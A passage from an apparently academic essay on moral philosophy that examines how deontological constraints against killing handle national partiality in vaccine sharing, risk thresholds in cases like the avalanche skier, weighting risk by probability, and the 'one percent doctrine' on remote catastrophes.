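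| Deaths a day at home | Lives saved at home | Lives saved abroad | Influenza standard | Weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 300 | Keep | Keep |
| 1,000 | 10 | 300 | Keep | Release |
| 100 | 10 | 300 | Release | Release |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | Release | Keep |

Under the influenza standard, a government may let 300 foreigners die to save ten residents in the second row. In the last row, it must let 100 residents die whom it could have saved, although the foreign gain is only three times as large. The standard's requirements change abruptly at a threshold, as they do in the takeover version of threshold deontology. A weighing rule avoids this abrupt change, but someone has to choose *w*, and officials would need forecasts for every country that might receive the doses.

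A sensible limit would probably combine the two. The priority a state gives its own people should depend on how badly off they are, so *w* could be high when hospitals are overflowing and fall towards 1 as the emergency passes. But however bad things are at home, the state should release a batch that would do enormously more good elsewhere.

Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, simulated the Covid pandemic in 152 countries. They estimate that 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021 if all countries had pooled their vaccine from the start of that year and shared it in proportion to the number of unvaccinated people. If nobody had changed their behaviour, deaths would have fallen by 39 per cent in low-income countries but risen by 22 per cent in high-income ones. If a government is permitted to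 favour its residents at all, it has a reasonable case for refusing to accept such a rise in their deaths.

Two of the model's other results count against waiting, though. When countries shared only after vaccinating everyone over 40, most of the benefit disappeared, because few reached that point before the middle of the year and by then the virus had swept through many poor countries. Sharing after vaccinating the over-65s did much better. If the countries that shared had also kept restrictions for longer, full sharing would have cut the worldwide death rate from 133 to 84 per 100,000. This supports the framework's requirement that governments use other reasonable measures before they use up vaccine, although Moore and colleagues call the size of any such change in behaviour highly speculative.

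Emanuel and colleagues allow governments to give their own residents some priority because, they argue, a government's legitimacy depends partly on protecting its residents' basic interests, including their health. Fabre accepts the framework only as second best. If she had to choose between rescuing a French person and a Colombian from a burning building, she would regard their lives as strictly equal. But a government that let its own people die in great numbers would lose their trust and could no longer run public services effectively. On her account, the priority should last only as long as that danger does.

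### What governments would have to give up

Other critics think the framework is too demanding. Countries that paid for the research might say they have earned enough vaccine for all their residents. The authors answer that these countries already get to go first, and that no country developed a vaccine alone. Scientists in many countries shared virus samples and ran trials, and Chile supplied a compound from the quillay tree for several candidate vaccines. Taxpayers who have bought the doses might make a similar claim to them. The authors reply that wealth shouldn't decide which country gets a life-saving vaccine, just as we don't give a scarce liver to the patient who can pay most for it.

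The comparison with livers is imperfect because some vaccines might not have existed without government money, whereas a donated liver exists whether or not a rich patient pays for it. Countries that funded vaccines do seem to have some special claim to doses, much as people who paid for a lifeboat have some claim to a seat. But that claim is strongest while their citizens are in danger of dying from Covid, which is when they may go first under the framework.

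Australians and South Koreans could object that they have already endured severe restrictions to keep deaths low. The framework doesn't require them to continue those restrictions. It lets them keep enough vaccine to end lockdowns and reopen schools, but not enough to drop masks and air filters while people elsewhere are dying. This reply is convincing if mild measures are enough to keep a country below the influenza level. If a country could stay below it only by keeping children at home for another year, that would not be reasonable under the framework, and the country could keep more doses.

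Some governments doubted that others would use the vaccine well. The authors agree that nobody should send doses to a country that would waste them, but point out that Britain, Israel and the United States all handled the early pandemic badly and then vaccinated people efficiently. Refusing people vaccine because their government is incompetent would make them suffer twice for its failures.

A government that shares vaccines while its neighbours hoard them will also have trouble explaining this to voters. Emanuel and colleagues therefore propose a binding agreement among rich countries. The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, and *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* treats this as a hopeful sign that they don't want to repeat the inequities of 2021.

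### When the state causes the danger

Fredette doubts that rich countries were bystanders, as the argument so far assumes. He imagines that Peter sees two children drowning. Peter knows one of them, who is in shallow water near a float. The other is a stranger in much greater danger, and Peter is partly to blame for that danger. Fredette thinks rich countries are in Peter's position, because their trade practices and greenhouse gas emissions have left poorer countries more exposed to new diseases and less able to treat them. He concludes that justice may require vaccinating people in poor countries first.

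It would be hard to work out how much any particular government contributed to Peru's death toll, and Fredette assumes that the virus came from animals. But he is right in principle that someone who has put a stranger in danger can't treat rescuing the stranger as an optional kindness that comes after helping friends.

Stopping a vaccine shipment that another country has already paid for is closer to harming that country than declining to donate doses is, because it takes something away instead of withholding a benefit. India and the United States both restricted vaccine exports for a time.

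The numbers change sharply when a state creates the danger itself. With *w* at 5, a government may keep doses that would save 1,000 residents unless they would save more than 5,000 foreigners. Now suppose it can save the same 1,000 residents only by running a vaccine factory that will release a deadly virus across the border. This breaks the constraint against killing, so the combined function from the ticking bomb case applies. Even if residents' lives still count five times over, which many defenders of partiality would deny, the government may go ahead only if the leak kills no more than nine foreigners:

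5 × 1,000 = 500 + 500 × 9.

So even if a state has generous permission to keep vaccine for its own people, that does little to justify endangering foreigners to protect them, whether with a leaking factory or hastily built AI. But a real government would more likely face only some chance of a leak.

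## The skier and the avalanche: when a risk of killing counts as killing

Running a factory that is sure to leak a deadly virus breaches the constraint against killing. It is harder to judge a factory that might leak, because nobody knows beforehand whether running it will kill anyone. Jackson and Smith (2006) raised the problem with a simpler case in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. A skier is heading down a mountain and will set off an avalanche that will kill ten people unless you shoot him dead. You can't tell whether he is trying to kill them or has no idea that anyone is below. Your moral theory allows you to kill a murderer to save his victims, but it absolutely forbids killing an innocent person, even one who is about to cause deaths by accident.

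Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, observes that many absolutists would let you shoot even a skier who meant no harm. He prefers the example of a criminal trial, which raises the same problem, because far fewer people dispute the ban on knowingly punishing the innocent.

There is a sense of "ought" that depends on what a person has reason to believe, so it doesn't help to say that you ought to shoot if and only if the skier is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with another of Jackson's cases. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and she can't find out which is which. The best drug for him is certainly B or C, yet she should obviously prescribe A. Anyone who believes in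 constraints therefore has to explain how they work in this sense of "ought".

### Three bad answers

An absolutist could forbid every act that has any chance of killing an innocent person. As with the drive before the promised lunch, this would rule out almost everything. Even stirring sugar into a friend's coffee would be forbidden, because the sugar might be arsenic.

The absolutist could instead forbid only acts that are certain to kill an innocent person. Since hardly anything is certain, this would forbid almost nothing. It would allow you to shoot a skier who was 99.9 per cent likely to be innocent if enough people were in the way of the avalanche.

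The remaining option is a risk threshold. You might be allowed to kill the skier only if he is at least 95 per cent likely to be guilty, so that the risk of killing an innocent man is at most 5 per cent. This is roughly how people think about criminal trials, but it is hard to say why the limit should be 5 per cent. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how there could be nothing wrong with a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise if a 28 per cent chance is strictly forbidden. The question is especially embarrassing for absolutists, because a risk threshold commits them to an unexplained number, and one attraction of their view was that they never had to explain why a constraint gives way at 1,000 lives and not at 900.

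Some absolutists hope to avoid this problem with the doctrine of double effect, which forbids harming innocent people intentionally but sometimes allows harm that one merely foresees. They reason that a bomber pilot may not know whether civilians will die, but surely knows whether he is aiming at them. Huemer replies that you can intentionally shoot a particular man without knowing whether he is innocent. He imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender, then says he never intended to harm the *innocent*, because the plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. Nobody should accept this defence. But if a pilot intentionally harms the innocent whenever he has good reason to think his victims are innocent, we face the original question of how good that reason must be.

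### Two skiers

A risk threshold also gives strange advice when someone faces more than one risk. Suppose that two skiers are coming down separate paths, each about to bury a different group of ten people. Each is 96 per cent likely to be a murderer, and the two probabilities are independent. Both skiers meet the 95 per cent standard, so you may shoot the first and you may shoot the second. But the probability that both are guilty is only

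0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216.

If you shoot both, the chance that you will kill at least one innocent person is nearly 8 per cent, well above the limit. So you may shoot each of them but not both. Philosophers call this a failure of *agglomeration*, the principle that if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both.

Some acts are harmless separately but dangerous together. In Huemer's example, a bomb disposal officer can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but if she cuts both it will explode. The skiers are different, because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is guilty. Huemer's principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", applies only when each act is permissible whether or not the agent also does the other. The two shots seem to meet this condition, so a risk threshold violates the principle.

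One possible solution is to apply the limit to the total risk a person takes over a series of acts. Once you have shot the first skier, you may shoot the second only if he is about 99 per cent likely to be guilty. He is less likely than that to be guilty, so the ten people below him die because you have already rescued somebody else.

Huemer shows that this approach would also force the courts to close. A court might convict people only when the chance that they are innocent is one in 20,000, a thousandth of the 5 per cent limit. No real court is that careful. Yet after 1,026 such convictions, the chance that it has punished at least one innocent person would pass 5 per cent. If jurors have to count only the risks they have personally taken, the standard of proof will depend on who is on the jury. A jury that has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might have to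 be 99 per cent sure next time, while a new jury would need to be only 95 per cent sure. Similarly, an old state would have used up its allowance of risk centuries ago and could not build a power station, whereas a new state could.

### Claims that belong to individuals

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that some absolutists can keep a risk threshold without these results. Lee-Stronach explains in *Morality Under Risk* (2018) that their solution is for people who think that constraints come from the rights of those affected and that only individuals have rights. Each skier has a right that you not shoot him unless he is at least 95 per cent likely to be guilty. You respect both rights if you shoot both men. The 8 per cent is the chance that you will kill at least one innocent person, but no individual bears that combined risk or can complain about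 it.

This describes well what each skier could say for himself. Whether you also shoot at someone on the next slope doesn't affect what you owe the first man. But Lee-Stronach points out that the solution depends on groups having no rights. Anyone who thinks nations have rights of their own would need to explain why these never conflict with the rights of individuals. The solution also depends on your owing the duty to particular people. If your duty is to avoid harming innocent people, whoever they turn out to be, the 8 per cent matters again and you may not shoot both.

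Huemer has a more damaging objection. Set the limit at 10 per cent and imagine Joe, a soldier in a just war, who can end the war and save many times more lives than he takes by any of three tactics:

1. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
2. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10 per cent chance that they are all innocent and a 90 per cent chance that they are all combatants.
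3. He can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, which will kill a million innocent people.

Anyone would rank the first tactic as the least bad and the third as by far the worst. But the brother's chance of dying is more than 10 per cent, so shooting him is absolutely wrong. Each resident of the ten cities has exactly a 10 per cent chance of dying, so firing the missile is within the limit. If Joe had to choose between shooting the brother and firing the missile, he would have to fire the missile and kill a million people.

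A defender could reply that Joe knows he will kill innocent people with the missile, even though he doesn't know which ones. That is true, but the reply counts the chance of killing at least one innocent person, and by that method shooting both skiers carries a risk of nearly 8 per cent. So the reply deals with the missile only by giving up the solution to the two skiers. The objection also matters for global risks, because if the limit is 5 per cent for each person, using a machine with a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone on earth violates nobody's rights.

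### An argument for 50 per cent

Tarsney uses *stochastic dominance*, an idea from decision theory, to try to explain where a risk threshold comes from. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, because each gives you a 50 per cent chance of winning at least $1 but only the second can pay $2. It is hard to think of a reason to choose a dominated option.

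Tarsney applies this to a half-remembered promise. You have tickets for a game this afternoon, but you may have promised your friend Petunia that you would help paint her house, and you can't reach her to ask. An absolutist about promises thinks that no amount of fun could justify breaking one. Tarsney represents this view by giving a kept promise a value of plus infinity and a broken one minus infinity. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. The table assumes a 50 per cent chance that you promised and shows how likely each option is to be worth at least a given amount.

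| | At least −∞ | At least 5 | At least 20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Game | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given value, and more likely to reach some, so you ought to paint. If the chance that you promised is only 49 per cent, the game has a 51 per cent chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has a 49 per cent chance, so neither option dominates. The threshold is therefore a 50 per cent chance that you promised. It falls to 40 per cent if there is a one in three chance that your team will lose and spoil your afternoon.

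The result is elegant, but a 50 per cent threshold is much too lax for killing. Tarsney admits that a judge should not stop worrying about punishing the innocent when the chance of it drops from 51 to 49 per cent. And if drug B had a 49 per cent chance of killing Jill's patient, she plainly should not prescribe it for a rash. He therefore argues only that an absolutist must at least think it more likely than not that an act breaches no constraint, and accepts that other principles may demand more caution.

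The argument also depends on that plus infinity. Suppose that breaking a promise is infinitely bad but keeping one is merely decent, and worth less than 20. Painting then has no chance of being worth 20, so it dominates the game only if you are *certain* that you promised, which was the second bad answer. Giving someone infinite credit for keeping a promise is odd, and giving it for not killing is odder still, since nearly everyone refrains from killing all the time without achieving anything by it. Tarsney thinks that people who are also very unsure how good their options are in other respects don't need the plus infinity, and that their threshold could be close to zero, but he only sketches how this would work for constraints.

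He answers the two-skier case by judging each choice separately. Deontologists already think you may not tell a lie now to stop yourself from telling five equally bad lies later, so they do not add up wrongs across choices. On this view, you may shoot both skiers because you may shoot each one, and the pair of shots has no risk level of its own.

Jackson and Smith also consider a case in which you are such a good shot that you could kill both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney says that you still make two choices, since you could have shot one man and spared the other. He compares this to a panel of buttons, one of which both sends a friend a white lie and steals $1,000 from a corporation for charity. Someone who presses it makes two decisions with a single movement. But if you can only shoot both skiers or neither, you make just one choice, with an 8 per cent risk. You would then have to let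 twenty people die, even though you would be allowed to kill the same two men if you could shoot them separately. Tarsney accepts this as a real drawback of his view.

### Risk as a different kind of act

In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) thinks it is a mistake to treat a 4 per cent risk of killing as 4 per cent of a killing. He calls this the *multiplicative model*. It suits consequentialists, who want to produce as much good as possible and can treat their choices like investments. But someone who refuses to lie because lying is disrespectful isn't trying to maximize respect. That reason doesn't imply that a small chance of saying something false is slightly disrespectful.

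In Tenenbaum's view, moral rules apply to kinds of intentional action, and risk affects which kind of action someone performs. Killing a person, endangering her life and exposing her to a trivial risk are different kinds of action with different rules. You ought not to kill, you may endanger someone only to secure a very significant good, and you may impose trivial risks much more freely.

Tenenbaum's main example is a truck driver taking food to a famine-stricken town. The quick route crosses farmland where children often play, and they are too short for the driver to see. During the school holidays the driver must not take this route, even though the food might then arrive too late. During the harvest a strictly enforced rule bans children from the farmland, so the driver should take it. A multiplier would say that the risk has dropped below some critical value. Tenenbaum would say that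 the driver would be endangering children during the holidays but not during the harvest.

He also thinks tiny differences in risk don't make a wrong act permissible. It is wrong to shoot at an attacker when a bystander is about to run into the line of fire, and it is still wrong if you aim a millimetre to one side, which makes you slightly less likely to hit her. Often we don't need to weigh risks because we can find out more. If you don't know whether your dinner guest is vegetarian, you should ask her. Learning that she has always lived in Texas makes it more likely that she eats meat, but she could still be vegetarian. Similarly, a government that doesn't know whether its new reactor is safe should normally test it before estimating how much danger its neighbours ought to tolerate.

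Tenenbaum's approach is much closer than any formula to how people talk about risk, and the duty to find out is a real advantage. But the skier leaves no time to find out, and Tenenbaum's rules help less with him. Shooting a man who is 96 per cent likely to be guilty imposes more than a trivial risk on him, but the rules don't settle whether it comes under the rule about killing or some other rule. Whether a risk is trivial also depends on how many people could die. A one in a million chance that your firework will kill a passer-by is trivial, but the same chance that it will kill everyone in Europe is not. Tenenbaum can accept this, because he allows that differences of degree can add up to a difference in kind. But someone then has to judge how probable and how large a harm must be before the risk is no longer trivial, and that judgement is close to the one he wanted to avoid.

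### What an absolutist cannot combine

Debates of this sort can go on indefinitely, with one side proposing rules and the other inventing skiers. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, looks for proofs instead. He sets out five conditions that a rule about risk ought to meet:

- *Action guidance*: every act is either permissible or impermissible.
- *Permissible risk*: some acts are permissible although they might breach a constraint.
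- *Impermissible risk*: some acts are absolutely impermissible although they are not certain to breach one.
- *Moral equivalence*: the verdict on a set of acts is the same whether we describe them one by one or as a series.
- *Moral dominance*: if you must choose between two equally good acts and one is less wrongful, only that one is permissible.

He proves that no absolutist theory can meet the first four conditions if it judges each act by its own features rather than against the alternatives. Such a theory needs some fixed limit, and in a sufficiently risky world a series of permissible risks will eventually exceed it. The theory also cannot satisfy moral dominance. If the only two options carry a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, a 5 per cent limit forbids both equally and gives no guidance on which to choose.

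An absolutist who compares options might try to maximise expected moral value, giving constraints a very high value. But Lee-Stronach proves that this also fails if the value of doing good adds up, because enough happiness will then outweigh any constraint and the theory will no longer be absolutist.

He also finds two rules that do meet all five conditions. Under one of them, you choose the option with the lowest expected wrongness and consider how much good you could do only to break ties. This is hardly better than banning every risk, because it permits risks only when every option is risky. If refusing to shoot breaches no constraint, you would have to let the ten people die rather than take a one in a billion chance of killing an innocent skier.

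The other rule puts a ceiling on how much good can count when it competes with a constraint. To see how this works, let killing an innocent person have a weight of 100, and let the value of saving *s* people be

6 × *s* / (*s* + 2),

which approaches 6 as *s* grows but never reaches it. (The numbers are invented.) No number of lives can justify certainly killing an innocent person, because 6 is less than 100. Saving ten people is worth 5, and a 4 per cent risk of killing an innocent skier has a weight of 4, so you may shoot one skier. The ceiling also produces a risk threshold without anyone having to add one, since no amount of good could justify a risk of 6 per cent or more. But if you shoot two skiers, the risks have a combined weight of 8, while saving twenty people is worth only about 5.5. You should therefore shoot one skier and let the other kill ten people.

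Lee-Stronach knows that he has to explain why one person's rescue should count for less because others have also been saved. He answers that the value of doing good depends partly on how you do it. If you made a whole society happy by torturing a child, he thinks, the happiness would do little or nothing to justify the torture. Kant similarly held that happiness is good only on the condition of a good will. This is a serious reason to discount benefits that someone obtains by wronging people, but it seems a poor reason to abandon the second group of ten, who would still die even though you had saved the first.

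### A price for each risk

Threshold deontologists have an easier way out, which Huemer recommends. If certainly breaching a constraint counts against an act with some finite weight *W*, then a probability *p* of breaching it can count with a weight of *p* × *W*. To apply this to killing, take the combined function from the ticking bomb case, with *s* lives saved and *v* victims. A risky act is then permissible only if

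*s* ≥ *p* × (500 + 500 × *v*).

For a single skier, the right-hand side is 1,000 × *p*. Ten people are in danger, so you may shoot only if the chance that he is innocent is 1 per cent or less. If that chance were 4 per cent, at least forty people would have to be in danger. The standard of proof now follows from the override threshold and the number of lives at stake, so nobody has to choose a separate risk threshold. It also seems right that a police marksman should need less certainty to shoot a man about to blow up a stadium than one about to kill a single hostage.

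The puzzle about two skiers also disappears. If each skier has a 0.8 per cent chance of being innocent, each shot must save eight lives to be justified, and it saves ten. Both shots together must save about sixteen lives, and they save twenty.

A single risk threshold is worst at handling the number of potential victims. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes absolute constraints as a safeguard for AI systems whose goals may be faulty, and objects to views that round all sufficiently small probabilities down to zero. On such a view, a small enough risk of killing a billion people is no worse than the same risk of killing one. A defender of the threshold could answer that the constraint disappears below the threshold but consequences still count, and killing a billion people has much worse consequences. The table shows that this answer only half succeeds. Its fourth column treats any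 risk above 5 per cent as a full breach, and below 5 per cent compares the lives saved with the expected deaths. The last column uses the formula above.

| Chance of killing innocents | Innocents who might die | Lives saved | Single 5% threshold | Weighted by risk and number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 10 | Permissible | Impermissible |
| 6% | 1 | 900 | Impermissible | Permissible |
| 4% | 1 billion | 50 million | Permissible | Impermissible |

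With a single threshold, you must let 900 people die because there is a 6 per cent chance that the man about to kill them doesn't realise what he is doing. But a government may take a 4 per cent chance of killing a billion people to save 50 million, because the expected deaths come to only 40 million. The constraint against killing gives those billion people no protection. On the weighted rule, the government could take that chance only to save about 20 billion people, more than the world's population.

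Barrington's own proposal is to multiply first and round afterwards. Suppose we round the expected number of innocent deaths to the nearest tenth. Shooting one skier at 4 per cent gives 0.04, which rounds to zero, so you may shoot. A 4 per cent chance of killing a billion people gives 40 million, so the absolute ban applies. This solves the problem of the billion, but shooting both skiers gives 0.08, which rounds up to 0.1, so the old puzzle returns. Barrington recognises that someone could split one large risk into many small ones, and suggests rounding more finely for people who have already taken risks, but that would again make the standard of proof depend on each juror's past.

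A more general argument for multiplying comes from Graham Oddie and Peter Milne. As Lazar describes it in *Duty and Doubt*, they claim that an extra percentage point of probability should matter equally wherever it falls, whether it raises a risk from 10 to 11 per cent or from 90 to 91. A single threshold of, say, 5 per cent breaks this rule, because a rise from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent would matter but one from 6 to 96 would not. Tenenbaum objects that Oddie and Milne assume we can measure the value of acts in numbers, which many deontologists deny. Absolutists can fairly make this objection, but threshold deontologists are in a weaker position to do so because they have already agreed to trade breaches of constraints against lives.

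Lazar has also argued that a killing wrongs its victim more seriously the more probable it was that he had done nothing to make himself liable to be killed. On this view, killing a skier who turns out to be innocent wrongs him more seriously if you thought the odds of his guilt were even than if you were 96 per cent sure he was guilty.

Multiplying doesn't remove every difficulty. Lee-Stronach says that Jackson and Smith (2016) extended their argument from absolutism to moderate deontology in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*, and the combined function has a problem of this kind even without any risk. Killing one person to save 750 is impermissible, because it would have to save 1,000, and so is killing another person to save another 750. But if we describe the two killings as a single act, that act has to save only 1,500 people, which it does, so it is permissible. Because the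 fixed part of the function is counted once per act, a government could reduce the number of people it has to save by calling a hundred separate operations one campaign. A simple ratio avoids this problem, but it also forbids killing ten million people to save the human race, which is why the fixed part seemed worth having. The best compromise may be to keep the fixed part small and to be suspicious when separate operations are described as one campaign.

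### Driving for chocolate

The weighted rule can also be too strict. Lazar remarks that many of us drive to the shops for chocolate, although this exposes people on the way to a small risk of serious harm. Suppose the trip has a one in 100 million chance of killing a pedestrian. If killing one person requires saving 1,000, the trip must do at least as much good as saving 0.00001 of a life. For someone with forty years left, that is about three and a half hours of life. Chocolate does less good than that, so the rule forbids the trip. A very large weight therefore brings back a mild version of the first bad answer.

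Part of the solution may be that a driver who kills someone by accident breaches a weaker constraint than a rifleman who shoots a man on purpose. If so, the weight of 1,000 is too high for the driver. Another part is that pedestrians benefit from other people's freedom to drive. Many of them have cars, and the rest eat food delivered by lorry. Nearly everyone is better off if society allows such risks than if it bans them, so each person has a good reason to accept the small risk that others impose.

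Foreigners often lack that reason. If a reactor near a border supplies electricity only to the country that built it, the people downwind on the other side share the danger but get none of the power, like the foreigners downstream of Goodin's dam. Their government might have reactors of its own, in which case the two countries impose risks on each other, as two drivers do. Otherwise, a state could be permitted to impose a risk on its own citizens but not on its neighbours, even if the probability of death is the same for both.

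Probability nevertheless makes partiality more useful to a state than it was when the harm was certain. Take the vaccine factory that saves 1,000 residents, each of whom again counts five times as much as a foreigner. A leak that was certain could kill no more than nine foreigners, but if there is only a 1 per cent chance of a leak, it may threaten up to 999:

5 × 1,000 = 0.01 × (500 + 500 × 999).

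The same goes for a state that can save 50 million citizens only by endangering a billion foreigners. At a 1 per cent risk, the weight it must give each citizen relative to each foreigner falls from just over 10,000 to about 100, which is still far more than any defender of national partiality asks for. At a risk of one in 10,000, the weight is about 1, and the state could justify the act with hardly any favouritism. These figures assume that the 50 million citizens will certainly die if the state does nothing. You knew that the avalanche was coming, but a government that fears a rival is usually also guessing whether its citizens will die if it doesn't act.

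## The one percent doctrine: whether a small chance of disaster can override a constraint

In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet told US Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. Cheney reportedly answered that if there was even a one per cent chance of such scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb, the government had to respond as if it were certain. The journalist Ron Suskind named his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* after this remark, and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview of the same title.

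When you shoot a skier who may be innocent, you don't know whether you are breaching a constraint. Cheney's remark is about a different uncertainty. A government may know that it is about to harm innocent people but not know whether the disaster it hopes to avert would otherwise happen.

According to The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, the doctrine guided American policy for years and made mere suspicion the standard for action. The Week's *The One Percent Doctrine*, a digest of reviews, links it to Suskind's account of how the United States tortured a mentally disturbed captive and then issued alerts about attacks on malls, banks and supermarkets. Consortium News, a harsh critic of the Bush administration, argued that Bush and Cheney saw Saddam Hussein as another danger of one per cent or more that they had to eliminate by invading Iraq.

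Cheney was right to take small chances of disaster seriously. If a nuclear attack would kill 200,000 people, a one per cent chance of it amounts to 2,000 expected deaths, and a government that waited for proof would be reckless. It could question the scientists and guard nuclear material without breaching any constraint. But treating the attack as a certainty means counting all 200,000 deaths, which is a hundred times too many. The doctrine also leads to a contradiction when the response could itself cause a disaster. If invading a country had a one per cent chance of driving its scientists to sell al-Qaeda a bomb, the government would have to treat that as a certainty too, and so would have to both invade and not invade.

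### Eight thousand expected lives

A more careful official would multiply. Suppose again that torturing the bomber's innocent brother is permissible if it will certainly save 1,000 people. This time there is no bomb in the city, but torturing him has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people on earth. The expected number of lives saved is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

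The official may torture the brother if expected lives count the same as certain ones, but not if torture is permissible only when it is *likely* to avert a disaster.

To see how far multiplying goes, let *q* be the chance that torturing *v* innocent people will save *s* others. The combined function from the ticking bomb case becomes

*q* × *s* ≥ 500 + 500 × *v*.

A one in a million chance of saving everyone would justify torturing fifteen people. A one per cent chance would justify torturing almost 160,000.

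These results are alarming, but requiring success to be likely also has troubling results. Suppose that terrorists have hidden nuclear bombs in ten cities with 100 million inhabitants in total, and torturing the brother has a 10 per cent chance of revealing where they are. It is hard to believe that an official may torture him to save 1,000 people for certain but not for a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 million.

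Anyone who accepts that may find it hard to stop. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. You accept, and he offers a hundred years, with a chance of working 0.1 per cent lower. Each swap multiplies the years by ten for a trivial extra risk, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

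Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. It may be *reckless*, giving up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. It may be *timid*, letting a tiny drop in probability outweigh any increase in the benefit. Or it may deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They show that the same problem arises for harms.

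The official can reason in similar steps, from saving 1,000 people for certain to saving ten times as many with slightly less certainty, and so on. If only people now alive count, the steps end at a one in eight million chance of saving all 8 billion of them, and no smaller chance could justify torturing the brother. But extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If a trillion future lives counted fully, a one in a billion chance of saving them would be enough. An official could probably invent a connection that remote between almost any prisoner and human extinction.

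A clever enough liar could exploit this. In the story of Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay his victim with an enormous number of happy days. However unlikely the victim thinks this is, the mugger can promise enough days to make handing over the wallet look like a good deal. Someone who wanted the brother tortured could likewise threaten a larger and larger massacre until the official's calculations favoured torture.

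One way to stop this is to cap how much the lives at stake can count. If any number of lives counts for at most 100,000, torturing one person is justified only if the chance of success is at least one per cent. But the cap also applies when success is certain, so the official would be permitted to torture no more than 199 people to save the entire human race. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of caps on how bad things can get, since further years of suffering don't seem to matter less when many have come before.

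A better safeguard is to count remote dangers on both sides. Torturing the brother might save the world by some improbable route, but it might also end the world, perhaps by provoking a revenge attack that starts a nuclear war. Suppose the chance that it saves everyone is one in a million and the chance that it kills everyone is 0.9 in a million. The net gain is then only 800 expected lives, which is too few to meet the threshold. Nobody can estimate such chances finely enough to know which is larger, so an official could seldom honestly say that torture passes the test. This safeguard fails when there is good evidence for a tiny probability, as there might be for an asteroid strike, and anyone who multiplies probabilities by lives then has to accept the result.

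### Ignoring remote disasters

The obvious alternative is to ignore any possibility below some limit. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues against this with a series of cases. Boris and Doris are military commanders who may not kill civilians, and each wants to test a new missile. Boris's missile has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray and hitting a building with 100 civilians in it. Doris's is equally likely to go astray, but it has a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting a building with 99 civilians in it and a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting one with 101. If both commanders ignore possibilities below 0.3 per cent, Doris may fire and Boris may not.

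The same trick can make a probable disaster seem negligible. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a nuclear bomb is in one of 200 cities, each equally likely. The chance for each city is then 0.4 per cent. An official who considers each city separately and ignores any chance below one per cent will conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

This problem has a fairly good solution. Barrington suggests that people who want to avoid breaching a duty should look at the total probability that an act will breach it, however they divide up the ways it might happen. The official could likewise ask how likely torture is to save at least 1,000 people, whichever city they live in.

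The failure to distinguish between small risks is harder to fix. Barrington imagines a clinician whose vaccine has a one in 100 million chance of being fatally defective. She mixes in a chemical that turns a dose pink and makes it a hundred times more likely to kill. If she ignores all risks below one in 500,000, she ignores both of these and has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose. She could lower the limit to somewhere between the two risks. But when a safer vaccine arrives, she has to lower it again, and the ordinary dose goes from being better than no vaccine to being worse than none.

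People who ignore small chances also ignore how many lives are at stake, as Barrington objected about the small risk of killing a billion people. Under the official's one per cent limit, a 1.1 per cent chance of saving 100,000 people (1,100 expected lives) makes torture permissible, but a 0.9 per cent chance of saving 8 billion people (72 million expected lives) doesn't count at all.

Finally, a possibility that someone ignores for one purpose may matter for another. Barrington's trumpeter has promised not to play while his housemate is at home, which happens on one random night a year. He ignores that chance and decides to play. A rich friend then offers to pay him $1 billion if the housemate is at home, in return for a penny if he isn't. The trumpeter must turn down the bet, though it is hugely in his favour, because he has ruled out the possibility that he would win. Similarly, a government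 that ignored a one in 500 chance of a deadly pandemic would have no reason to stockpile vaccine.

A defender of constraints can avoid this by ignoring small chances only when they would help override a constraint. Stockpiling vaccine wrongs nobody, so the government can still consider the small chance of a pandemic when deciding how much to buy. The restriction makes moral sense, because the brother can demand stronger evidence than a taxpayer can. But the jump at one per cent remains, and the official still has to explain why 72 million expected lives carry no weight against the constraint.

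Multiplying seems to be the better of the two methods, provided the official uses honest numbers. That condition is hard to meet, because the ticking bomb case obscures most of the numbers that matter.

### What the ticking bomb leaves out

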